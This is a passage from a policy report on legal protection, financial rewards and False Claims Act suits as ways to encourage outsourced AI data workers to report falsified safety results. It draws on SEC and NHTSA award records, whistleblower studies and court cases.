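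The 100 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the number of respondents. If ten randomly chosen insiders had all doubted the government, as many as a quarter of all insiders could still plausibly trust it. With 100 respondents, that share would be at most about 3 per cent. AIWI's respondents were also not a random sample, because people who take a survey from a whistleblowing charity are likely to have thought about the subject already. They may be more distrustful than their colleagues, but they are probably also better informed, so the lack of awareness among all insiders could be above 55 per cent.

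These results also provide little information about outsourced workers. AIWI interviewed employees and contractors and found that many did not know or understand their company's system, but it did not give separate figures for contractors. A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to "any employee" of six large developers. It includes questions that only insiders could answer, to filter out impostors. This is a reasonable precaution, but it could also exclude vendors' raters who have worked on a developer's model for years but have never been to the developer's office.

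### Does missing protection cause the silence?

Some outsourced workers probably stay silent because the law does not protect them, and advocates of wider whistleblower laws often assume that this is the main reason. If it were, people with legal protection should be much readier to report, but the available evidence that they are is weak. Many of the insiders AIWI surveyed presumably worked in California, whose general statute protects employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities. They were still largely unaware of their companies' policies and had no confidence in the government.

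People with much better job prospects than data labellers also fear for their careers. San Francisco Public Press reported that Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told an interviewer she had been terrified of never getting another job in technology. It is easier for a law to compensate someone for a lost job than to make other companies hire them.

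Many raters could not report the developer even with perfect protection, because they do not know whose model they are rating. In the published cases, the workers usually did know. Sama's annotators were watching footage from Meta's glasses, and GlobalLogic's raters knew they were working on Google's products. This may be because secrecy about the client keeps other cases from reaching the public, although journalists may also prefer stories about famous companies.

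Other workers may not realise they have seen anything serious. Koch recalls a senior member of a developer's safety staff who said that their difficulty in judging risks was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. A rater who has two minutes per task and does not know how the ratings are used is in a much worse position to judge. The rater may assume, sometimes correctly, that an order to mark dangerous answers as safe is part of an experiment.

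Knowing the law can also affect whether a worker's report qualifies for protection. Koch describes someone at Google who complained about research misconduct, lost their job and eventually won a settlement. The complaint happened to include the word "fraud", which helped bring it under whistleblower law. A labeller who writes "these ratings look wrong" may be describing equally serious misconduct but would have a weaker claim.

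Money probably affects whether workers speak up at least as much as law does. Labenz says his position was relatively easy because his income did not depend on OpenAI. A worker named Fuentes told AFP that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but an NDA kept her from naming the company. Workers who cannot safely complain about their own wages are unlikely to take the risk of reporting a chatbot's safety problems.

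Each obstacle further reduces the number of reports, so removing only one may not achieve much. Suppose that 100 raters each see a serious problem. If half of them recognise it as serious and 45 per cent of those know where to report it, as AIWI's figures for insiders would suggest, about 22 are able to report. If a fifth of these would report without legal protection and two-fifths with it, protection would raise the number of reports from four or five to nine. Telling all the raters where to report, without changing the law, would raise it to ten, and doing both would raise it to 20. The shares willing to report are invented, and raters may well be less likely than insiders to recognise a serious problem or know where to report it, but the example shows why a new law would achieve more if someone told the raters about it.

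In 2022, New York extended its whistleblower law to independent contractors. Researchers could test the effect of this protection by asking freelance raters there and in neighbouring states whether they had reported a concern and whether they knew the law. If few of the New Yorkers had heard of the change, similar reporting rates in both places would be little evidence of what protection can do.

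A large data vendor could run a better experiment by randomly assigning projects to two groups. In one group, it would tell workers who the client was and how to contact the client's safety team. In the other, it would also give workers an enforceable promise that nobody would lose work for making a report. The difference in safety reports between the groups would show how much the promise affected reporting.

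## Studies of whether rewards bring reports

Advocates of paying whistleblowers expect rewards to bring in reports that officials would not otherwise receive. This is hard to test, because researchers seldom find the people who knew something and kept quiet. The evidence comes from the records of two US programmes, case studies of well-known whistleblowers, statistics on exposed frauds, and experiments.

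### The SEC's programme

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in a case with more than $1 million in sanctions. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), everyone who qualifies in a case shares that amount, and their information must be original and given voluntarily. It can come from their own analysis or from what they saw at work, so people outside the offending company can qualify.

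If the largest possible award would probably not exceed $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30 per cent. It may pay less if the whistleblower gave little help, waited too long, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. In larger cases, it considers factors such as how useful the information was, and may pay more to a whistleblower who used the company's own reporting channel. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it. A rater who changed hundreds of scores on a manager's orders before reporting the manager might lose part of an award for taking part in the misconduct.

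A whistleblower can also help a great deal and get nothing. In one 2025 case, a person explained complicated transactions to SEC investigators, identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time, but the SEC paid no award because it had not collected any money in the case.

Annual payouts vary widely. The 2024 figures below come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

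| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total paid (at least) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The typical award is much smaller than these averages. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size* found that, partway through fiscal 2026, three people had received nearly 90 per cent of the $88 million awarded so far, including one award of $50 million. Fourteen people had received less than $500,000 each.

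Excluding two people who each year sent thousands of tips between them, whistleblower tips to the SEC rose by more than a third in 2025, while payouts fell by three quarters. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, including about 12,000 from those two people. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives a total of about 24,980 for 2024. The same two people sent more than 14,000 of those. Everyone else therefore sent fewer than 11,000 tips in 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025.

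This shows that the number of tips is a poor measure of whether rewards work. It does not mean that rewards are useless, because awards go to people who reported years earlier, and few potential whistleblowers probably follow the annual totals.

The $60 million awarded in 2025 works out to about $4,000 for each of those 15,000 tips. Someone with solid documents has a far better chance of an award than the average tipster, but someone with only a suspicion would be unwise to risk a job for the money.

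The SEC gave no staff figure for the programme in its 2025 report. Critics cited by Beri and Baker put the team that sifts tips at only 30 to 50 people. Each person on a team that size would have had to handle 540 to 900 tips in 2025. The agency as a whole lost 17 per cent of its staff that year, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC Office of the Inspector General's *Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) warned that the departures affected every major challenge it had identified.

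Future awards also depend on how much the SEC collects from wrongdoers. In fiscal 2026, the SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but a court treated $235 million of that as already satisfied in a separate case. Even if the SEC collected all the rest, and all of it resulted from whistleblowers' tips, the awards could not exceed about $258 million.

### The vehicle-safety programme

The closest existing model for an AI supply chain is the vehicle safety whistleblower programme that Congress created in 2015. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs it on nearly the same terms as the SEC's programme, with the same percentages and $1 million threshold. But the statute, as quoted in NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination*, defines a whistleblower as "any employee or contractor of a motor vehicle manufacturer, part supplier, or dealership".

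Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identified the recipient of NHTSA's first award as Kim Gwang-ho, a former engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. Kim had evidence that a design flaw was making engines in Hyundai and Kia cars seize up and sometimes catch fire. He raised the problem inside Hyundai and was rebuffed, so in August 2016 he took his documents to NHTSA. Hyundai fired him later that year, accusing him of leaking trade secrets.

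Kim's information led NHTSA to open two investigations. The agency concluded that the companies had been too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of $210 million, but the government collected only $81 million. The rest was deferred or set aside for the companies to spend on safety improvements. Kim asked for $41.1 million. In November 2021, more than five years after his first visit, NHTSA awarded him $24.3 million, the maximum 30 per cent of what the government had collected.

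An AI version of the law that replaced "part supplier" with "data vendor" would cover freelance raters and vendors' quality reviewers. It would probably not cover an unpaid evaluator from a nonprofit, who is neither an employee nor a contractor of anyone in the supply chain. Kim's case suggests that people working abroad could still receive an award.

The vehicle-safety law may offer awards to some people whom it does not protect from retaliation. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* describes the law's ban on retaliation as protecting "an employee", so a parts supplier's freelancer could earn an award but have no claim under the ban if they lost a contract for reporting. The Dodd-Frank Act has the same mismatch.

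A worker may report a dangerous defect to NHTSA even if nobody has broken the law, but the agency can pay an award only if the case ends in penalties. If a manufacturer recalled its cars as soon as a worker raised the alarm, the worker might prevent more deaths than Kim did and earn nothing. An AI programme copied from this one would pay more for exposing a cover-up after a model's release than for getting the model fixed beforehand.

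NHTSA did not publish its detailed rules, *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2024), until nine years after Congress created the rewards. It then delayed enforcing them until 20 March 2025 so that newly appointed officials could review them, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). In March 2026 its public list of awards still contained only Kim's. His case shows that a reward programme can work across a border and in a safety field, but not whether the reward led him to come forward, since he had already tried to get the problem fixed inside Hyundai, when no government would have paid him for doing so.

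### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what motivates and deters whistleblowers to advise governments on setting up an AI whistleblower office. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and recorded up to 58 facts. Where their sources left some cases unclear, they give a range whose low end counts only confirmed cases and whose high end includes the unclear ones.

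| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The 27 per cent with a financial motive were eight of 30 people. Some of them expected money from their own organisation, as an auditor might for finding a problem. Only five, or 17 per cent, hoped for money from outside, such as a government reward. But no reward was available to most of the 30. Beri and Baker could identify only four who had used a legal process that might have paid them, and one of those four had filed a complaint about retaliation. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would respond to a government reward.

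Only two people in the sample were clearly from outside the offending organisation. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, worked out that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, and Erin Brockovich investigated water pollution by a Californian energy company while working for a law firm. The researchers could not tell whether the anonymous source of the Panama Papers was an insider. Neither Markopolos nor Brockovich worked in the supply chain of the company they exposed, so the study includes no clear case of someone in a data vendor's position.

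The insiders were also very different from most data workers. About 80 per cent were mid-level employees or executives, and at least half of the whole sample had a postgraduate degree. At least 90 per cent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. A rater who scores one answer at a time may have evidence of misconduct without knowing its scope or nature.

The SEC's records suggest that outsiders are less rare than the 30 cases imply. Beri and Baker cite the SEC's finding that 62 per cent of whistleblowers were insiders, so 38 per cent were outsiders. Some of those outsiders may have been investors or competitors rather than people who worked for a supplier.

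The researchers note that all 30 whistleblowers were successful and that famous cases may be unrepresentative. Studying famous cases could inflate the measured rate of retaliation, because a story about someone who lost everything attracts more attention. The sample is also small. Given chance and the unclear cases, the true rate of retaliation among similarly famous whistleblowers could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent.

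Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers. This is a reasonable conclusion, but it rests more on other people's research than on their own cases, few of which involved a reward.

### Statistics on exposed frauds

The best-known statistical study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), identified who exposed each of 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than either auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent).

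Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared healthcare with other industries to estimate the effect of financial rewards. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so an employee who exposes fraud can often earn a reward through a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. In an earlier version of the paper (2007), they also found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government did not increase frivolous suits.

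The gap between 41 and 14 per cent is large, but rewards may not explain all of it. Hospitals and drug companies keep detailed billing records, which could make fraud easier for their staff to prove. Healthcare cases were also a minority of a small sample. The share of frauds exposed by employees can also rise without more frauds coming to light. If a nurse hoping for a reward reports a fraud a month before a journalist would have found it, the employees' share rises but the number of exposed frauds stays the same.

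Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, came closer to isolating the effect of money. They studied whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act, using differences in how much a whistleblower could expect to gain. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. They also raised the share of suits that the government joined and the share that settled. Both shares should have fallen if the extra suits had been mostly baseless. The researchers found no evidence that stronger incentives stopped employees from reporting internally first.

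These results are better evidence for rewards than a comparison between industries is. But a settlement is an imperfect sign of merit, because companies sometimes pay to end a weak case. People who sue under the False Claims Act have also usually found a lawyer willing to take the case. A data labeller in Nairobi who has never spoken to an American lawyer might not respond to a larger reward.

Rewards could also prevent misconduct by making managers fear exposure more. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College. Lee studied companies exposed to state versions of the False Claims Act that allow qui tam suits, and concluded that the incentives these laws give whistleblowers can help deter fraud.

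Deterrence is particularly hard to measure because researchers can count only the frauds that someone discovers. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds a year and 20 are discovered. A new reward deters 20 of the frauds and raises the detection rate to 30 per cent. Of the remaining 80 frauds, 24 are now discovered, so recorded fraud rises even though actual fraud has fallen by a fifth. A study that finds a decline in recorded fraud despite better detection may therefore understate the deterrent effect. But if the law has only made companies better at hiding fraud, researchers will mistake the decline in recorded fraud for deterrence.

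### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers can offer a reward to some people and not others, and count those who stay silent. For *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) simulated a small workplace in a laboratory. Breaking the law benefited the firm and harmed members of the public, and employees who knew about it could report it. The researchers varied whether reporting earned money and whether other people could express approval or disapproval of the employee's choice.

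Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report, but did not substantially weaken the effect of other people's judgement. That judgement encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm the firm was causing, and discouraged it when the public was less aware. This is worrying for data workers, since most people don't know what a falsified safety rating is or why it matters. A rater who reports one might get little public approval and face hostility from colleagues who lose their project.

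In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 US employees about how they would respond to illegal conduct at work. Different versions of the survey included a monetary reward, protection from retaliation, a duty to report or a penalty for failing to report. Money was most useful when the misconduct did not offend people much. When it did offend them, a duty to report could be enough, and a reward sometimes made them less willing to report.

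Participants in a laboratory risk a small sum of money, while Kim lost his job. Survey respondents risk nothing and may answer as they wish they would act. Both designs are therefore more useful for comparing incentives than for predicting how many real workers would report.

Wallmeier reviewed the experimental research in 2023. As Beri and Baker summarise it, the review found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that experiments conflict on whether the money displaces moral motives.

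### Whether money displaces moral motives

The worry about displacement comes from research on other kinds of good deeds. In an experiment reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), Israeli school students collected for charity door to door. Unpaid groups collected an average of about 239 shekels, those promised 1 per cent of what they raised about 154, and those promised 10 per cent about 219. The researchers paid the students from separate funds, so the charities lost nothing from the commission itself. A small payment apparently led students to treat a good deed as a badly paid job, and a larger one only partly reversed the drop in collections.

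A reward for whistleblowing could have the same effect in two ways. It could change how whistleblowers see themselves, so that someone who would have reported out of duty starts to wonder whether the reward is worth the trouble. It could also change how others see them, since colleagues may assume that anyone who reports is doing it for the money, and a company's lawyers will suggest this in court.

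Defenders of rewards can point to people who kept their moral motives when money was available. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry who had used a law that could pay them 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. The whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half of them also reported health problems caused by stress, which suggests that seeking the money was hard on them. However, people who have received a large award have a good reason to say their motives were moral. The study also could not include anyone who had decided not to report because of the prospect of payment.

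Another defence is that nobody has to take the money, since the SEC pays awards only to whistleblowers who apply for them. Declining an award helps a whistleblower's self-image but does less for their reputation, because colleagues may still suspect a financial motive unless the tip was anonymous.

The dispute also matters less than it first appears, because a reward can displace some moral motivation and still increase reports. Suppose 100 people know about a fraud and 20 of them would report it without payment. If a reward puts off five of the 20 but persuades 15 others, reports rise to 30. To show that rewards backfire, a study has to find a fall in total reporting, as Feldman and Lobel did for some offensive misconduct. The laboratory results and the False Claims Act data both point to a rise.

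Given this evidence, a government that pays for reports should avoid token sums. A $500 award for exposing a falsified safety test would probably not compensate anyone for the risk, and it might deter people who would have reported for free.

### How far the results carry over to AI safety

The statistics and most of the experiments indicate that a substantial reward increases reports of clear lawbreaking among people who know about both the misconduct and the reward. The SEC's and NHTSA's records are consistent with this but much weaker evidence, because neither programme has a comparison group. None of the studies tested outsourced AI workers.

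These workers' low pay is a reason to expect a stronger effect. If the SEC collected just over $1 million in a case, a sole whistleblower would receive at least $100,000, more than four times what the median worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earns in a year. The same sum would mean much less to a researcher like Daniel Kokotajlo, who put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But people are also more tempted to exaggerate when an award is large compared with their income, so an AI programme that attracted many raters would need enough staff to check their claims.

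Financial fraud is illegal by definition, but a dangerous AI model may break no law. Without a violation, there is no penalty from which to pay an award. A bounty paid from penalties can therefore encourage reports only about AI risks that legislators have already regulated.

The kind of misconduct probably matters too. Feldman and Lobel's results suggest that rewards would add little, and might even do harm, if a worker found that a developer was knowingly about to release a model that could help kill thousands of people. Most people would be outraged by that even without a reward. Rewards look more promising for less shocking violations, such as a falsified table in a safety report or a test that nobody ran. A worker might see these as paperwork problems, but a regulator could learn a great deal from them.

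A reward could give workers who each have only part of the evidence a reason to combine it. The SEC can divide an award among people who report together, and in fiscal 2025 one group shared about $12 million. In the invented example, the evaluator suspects that the published 1 per cent figure is false, and the agency worker has seen the real one. Together they could give a regulator a much stronger case than either could alone. But they would first have to find each other, and sharing information might breach both their confidentiality agreements. A lawyer who represented both could reduce that risk.

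Kim waited more than five years, which would also be much harder for a labeller who needs next month's rent. Even a very large award may therefore do little to offset the immediate risk of losing work.

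## Private suits under the False Claims Act

Kim Gwang-ho, the former Hyundai engineer, could earn an award only because a government agency decided to pursue the company. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, a whistleblower (called the relator) can start the case by bringing a qui tam suit on the government's behalf.

Relators filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Over $5.7 billion of the total related to healthcare, so lawyers and judges have much less experience applying the Act to software.

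### How a suit proceeds

The relator's lawyer files the complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and the accused company, and gives the government the evidence. The government then has at least 60 days to investigate, and a judge can extend that period for good cause. A whole case can take years. According to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, one against the technology company Cisco began in 2011 and settled in 2019, and one against the rocket maker Aerojet lasted from 2015 to 2022.

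After investigating, the Justice Department either joins the suit and takes charge of it or declines, in which case the relator can continue alone. In fiscal 2024, suits that the government joined brought in nearly $2.2 billion, while those that relators pursued alone brought in $217 million, according to The Government Contractor (2025). The government joins the stronger cases, which must explain some of that gap.

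The government can also join a suit it had declined and have it dismissed over the relator's objection. Judge Branch (2026), in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, notes that courts must allow the dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases".

A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator normally receives 15 to 25 per cent if the government joined the suit and 25 to 30 per cent if it did not, and the company also pays the relator's legal fees. A judge can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing. A rater who changed scores on a manager's orders would probably keep the normal share, because the rater did not plan the fraud.

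### Who can be a relator

The Act lets any "person" sue, whether or not they worked for the accused company. Freelance raters, vendors' employees and unpaid evaluators can therefore sue a developer, even those who could not sue it for retaliation.

Organisations can be relators too. Branch cites a suit against General Electric by the advocacy group Taxpayers Against Fraud, and a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) cites one by Relator LLC. In *Island Industries v. Sigma* (2025), a maker of pipe fittings won a suit accusing a competitor of evading import duties. A testing nonprofit or a rival AI developer could presumably also sue.

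The Act has no nationality or residence requirement. Dinesh Thakur, who had worked for the drug company Ranbaxy in India, received about $48.6 million in 2013 after he reported that the company had falsified test data. The worker in Nairobi could therefore be a relator, even though US retaliation law probably would not protect them. But courts require relators to have a lawyer, so the worker would need to find an American one willing to wait years for payment.

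Three other rules matter to people who know only part of the story:

- The complaint must describe the fraud in specific detail, which is difficult for a rater who has never seen a contract or an invoice.
- Only the first relator to file can sue over the same basic facts, so people with different pieces of evidence should file together.
- Someone whose allegations are already public, for example in the news, can usually sue only if they have independent knowledge that adds something important. Talking to a journalist first can therefore be costly.

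### When misconduct becomes a false claim

To win, the relator must show that someone claimed federal money, that a statement connected with the claim was false, that the company knew this or recklessly avoided finding out, and that the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay.

The leading case on the last requirement is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents learned that many of the staff treating her had lacked the required licences or supervision, which the clinic had not mentioned when it billed Medicaid for therapy. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false because of what it leaves out, if the omission makes its specific statements misleading. But it called the materiality test "demanding". Labelling a contract requirement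 a condition of payment does not make every breach of it material, and if the government keeps paying despite knowing about a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material.

A developer can make a false claim by overstating what its model can do or by staying silent about a serious defect. Panellists took much the same view in Whistleblower Network News' *The False Claims Act's Shifting Landscape Amidst the Surge of AI*. A case based on silence would be harder to prove, because the relator must connect the defect to something the developer told the agency or agreed to provide.

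Developers that sell nothing to the government can also be liable. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) points out that the Act covers anyone who "causes" a false claim. If a developer sells a model to a defence contractor, knows that the model must meet government requirements and lies about whether it does, the developer could be liable when the contractor invoices the government.

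O'Melveny, which defends companies in these cases, expects more suits about AI. But in its examples of official action over exaggerated AI claims, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC acted under laws other than the False Claims Act. More federal money is at stake, however, as the potential value of federal AI contracts grew from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025).

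### The cybersecurity settlements

The closest precedents are cases against companies that overstated the security of their systems to the government. The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in such cases in fiscal 2025, triple the previous year's total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

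The details of the five settlements in the table come mainly from Justice Department announcements, including *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4 Million* and *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, and from ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*.

| Company | Settlement | Allegation | Who reported it | Relator's share |
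|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing machines with security flaws and falsely said they met standards | A former director | $1.9 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Did not meet security terms in defence contracts and subcontracts | A former director of engineering | $1.5 million |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Reported a false security score | Its head of security | About $850,000 |
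| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Reported a false security score | Two former members of the university's security team | $201,250 |
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | Lacked security controls that its Navy contracts required | Nobody; a government assessment found the problem | None |

Illumina's case is the most useful for AI because it concerned a product with a hidden weakness. According to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc*, the government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. By the same reasoning, a relator with evidence of a false AI safety report would not have to wait for someone to be hurt. The settlement did not establish Illumina's liability, so it is a guide to what the Justice Department will pursue, not a binding precedent.

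MORSECORP's case closely resembles the false ratings in the invented example. The company had told the Defense Department that its security score was 104, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the real score was -142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. MORSECORP later admitted overstating its score, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Receives $850,000 for Alleging Defense Contractor's Cybersecurity Shortcomings*. The consultant knew the true score, as an outside evaluator might, but the company's own head of security filed the suit.

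All the relators in the table were current or former insiders, and most were senior. They would have known what their organisations had promised the government, something a data vendor's rater usually does not know.

AI safety also lacks the detailed standards that made these cases possible. Defence contracts require specific security controls that a contractor either has or lacks, but O'Melveny describes federal guidance on AI risk as high-level. An agency could fix much of this by writing the developer's safety results into its contract. The government has already used contract terms to influence companies' internal practices. A 2025 executive order requires contractors to certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes and to agree that this is material to payment. Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* reports that whistleblowers' suits have since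 led to settlements with Deloitte and Lockheed Martin over diversity practices. Requiring a similar certificate for safety reports would not need a new law, although the next president could withdraw the requirement.

### A suit the government stopped

A recent vaccine-trial case shows how much a relator depends on the government. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

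Jackson sued Pfizer, Ventavia and the company managing the trial. She alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, without which the agency would not have authorised the vaccine that the government then bought. The government declined to join the suit but later intervened to have it dismissed, saying that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that the litigation would burden federal agencies. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the government's right to do this in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026). The court also upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim.

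Jackson was in much the same position as a data vendor's employee, and the Act let her sue her employer's client. But no court decided whether the data were false. An administration that wanted its agencies to adopt AI quickly could give similar reasons for ending even a well-founded suit over a false safety report.

### The example, worked twice

Suppose the developer in the invented example sells its model to a federal agency for $20 million and sends 12 monthly invoices. The agency chose the model partly because of the 1 per cent figure in the safety report.

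The invoices are claims for federal money. The report is false, and the manager who ordered the new ratings knew why the figure had fallen. The developer's best defence is that the falsehood was not material, so the relator would want emails or purchasing documents showing that the agency relied on the safety figure.

Damages depend on what the agency lost. If a court accepted that the model was worthless to the agency, the loss would be $20 million and triple damages would be $60 million. If the agency got a usable model worth $16 million, the loss would be $4 million and triple damages would be $12 million. If the government joined the suit, the relators would share $9 million to $15 million in the first case and $1.8 million to $3 million in the second. Penalties, at very roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per invoice, would add little.

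The agency worker, who saw both figures, would make the strongest single relator. The chemist could add the manager's order, and the evaluator could add independent test results. Together they could describe the fraud in the detail courts require, but they would still need to prove that the developer used the report to make the sale.

The value of a suit depends heavily on the price the government paid. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages on a $1 sale would be $3, so the relators would be suing for little more than the penalties. Few lawyers would take such a case, even if the model was very dangerous.

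If the developer sells the same model, with the same report, only to consumers, the suit fails because nobody has claimed federal money. This is true even though the public is in as much danger and consumers may have paid for something they would not otherwise have bought. The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could act against the developer for deceiving customers, but the raters would get no share of the penalty.

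### The constitutional challenge

Companies have argued for decades that Congress cannot let private people enforce federal law in this way. A Fifth Circuit panel partly agreed in *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* (1999), but the full court reversed that ruling in 2001. A trial court, the Middle District of Florida (2024), later dismissed a qui tam suit, holding that a relator is an officer of the United States, whom the Constitution requires the government to appoint. The relator, a Florida doctor named Clarissa Zafirov, had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they used false diagnosis codes to get more money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.

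The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Writing for the court, Judge Branch reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case, pays at most a one-time award and cannot pass to another whistleblower. The court sent two other arguments back to the trial court without deciding them: that relators exercise power the Constitution gives only to the president, and that the president has too little control over them.

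Qui tam suits therefore remain lawful everywhere in the country, but their future is uncertain. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* recounts that three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against the suits, but that in May 2026 the Court declined to take up the issue. Dinsmore also reports that, as of September, the Third Circuit had sent another appeal to mediation and the Fifth Circuit had not yet decided *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*.

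The government's power to end suits like Jackson's frustrates relators, but it may help qui tam survive legal challenges because it is good evidence that the president controls the litigation. A new AI law that let relators continue against the government's wishes would be much easier to challenge.

### A qui tam clause for AI

Congress could let private people sue over violations of an AI safety law even when the government has lost no money. That law would first have to impose a duty, such as California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The relator would represent the United States, as under the False Claims Act, but the government's injury would be the violation of its law rather than fraud against it as a customer. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court said that the government suffers an injury to its sovereignty when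 its laws are broken, as well as a financial injury from fraud. Whether an injury to sovereignty alone would be enough for a relator to sue is less certain.

A state could pass such a clause with less constitutional risk, because the argument about presidential power does not apply to state law. California already lets employees sue for penalties under its Labor Code and keep a share, even when the state has lost no money.

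The law would have to set a penalty because there would be no government loss to triple. A small penalty would attract few suits. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so a relator with a 30 per cent share could receive at most $300,000 per violation, and a lawyer taking a third of that would earn $100,000 for what might be years of work. The law could make the developer pay the relator's legal fees, as the False Claims Act does, or tie the penalty to the model's revenue.

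Very large penalties can also face constitutional challenges. In *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, a jury found tens of thousands of fraudulent Medicare claims that cost taxpayers more than $2 million, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, argued that the judgment the relator wanted would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine. However, in *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million over a loss of $755.54. A judge would have little basis for comparing a fine with the harm if an AI model was dangerous but had not yet hurt anyone.

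Patent law shows the risk of letting people sue when they have suffered no loss. An old statute let anyone sue a company that put false patent markings on its products, for up to $500 per offence, and keep half the money. After a court ruled in 2009 that each falsely marked product was a separate offence, people filed hundreds of suits. One concerned more than 21 billion disposable cup lids, for which the maximum fine would have been over $10 trillion. In 2011 Congress limited private suits to people who had suffered a competitive injury from the false marking. An AI law that set a penalty for each user or each chatbot answer would risk the same outcome, so one penalty for each false report would be safer.

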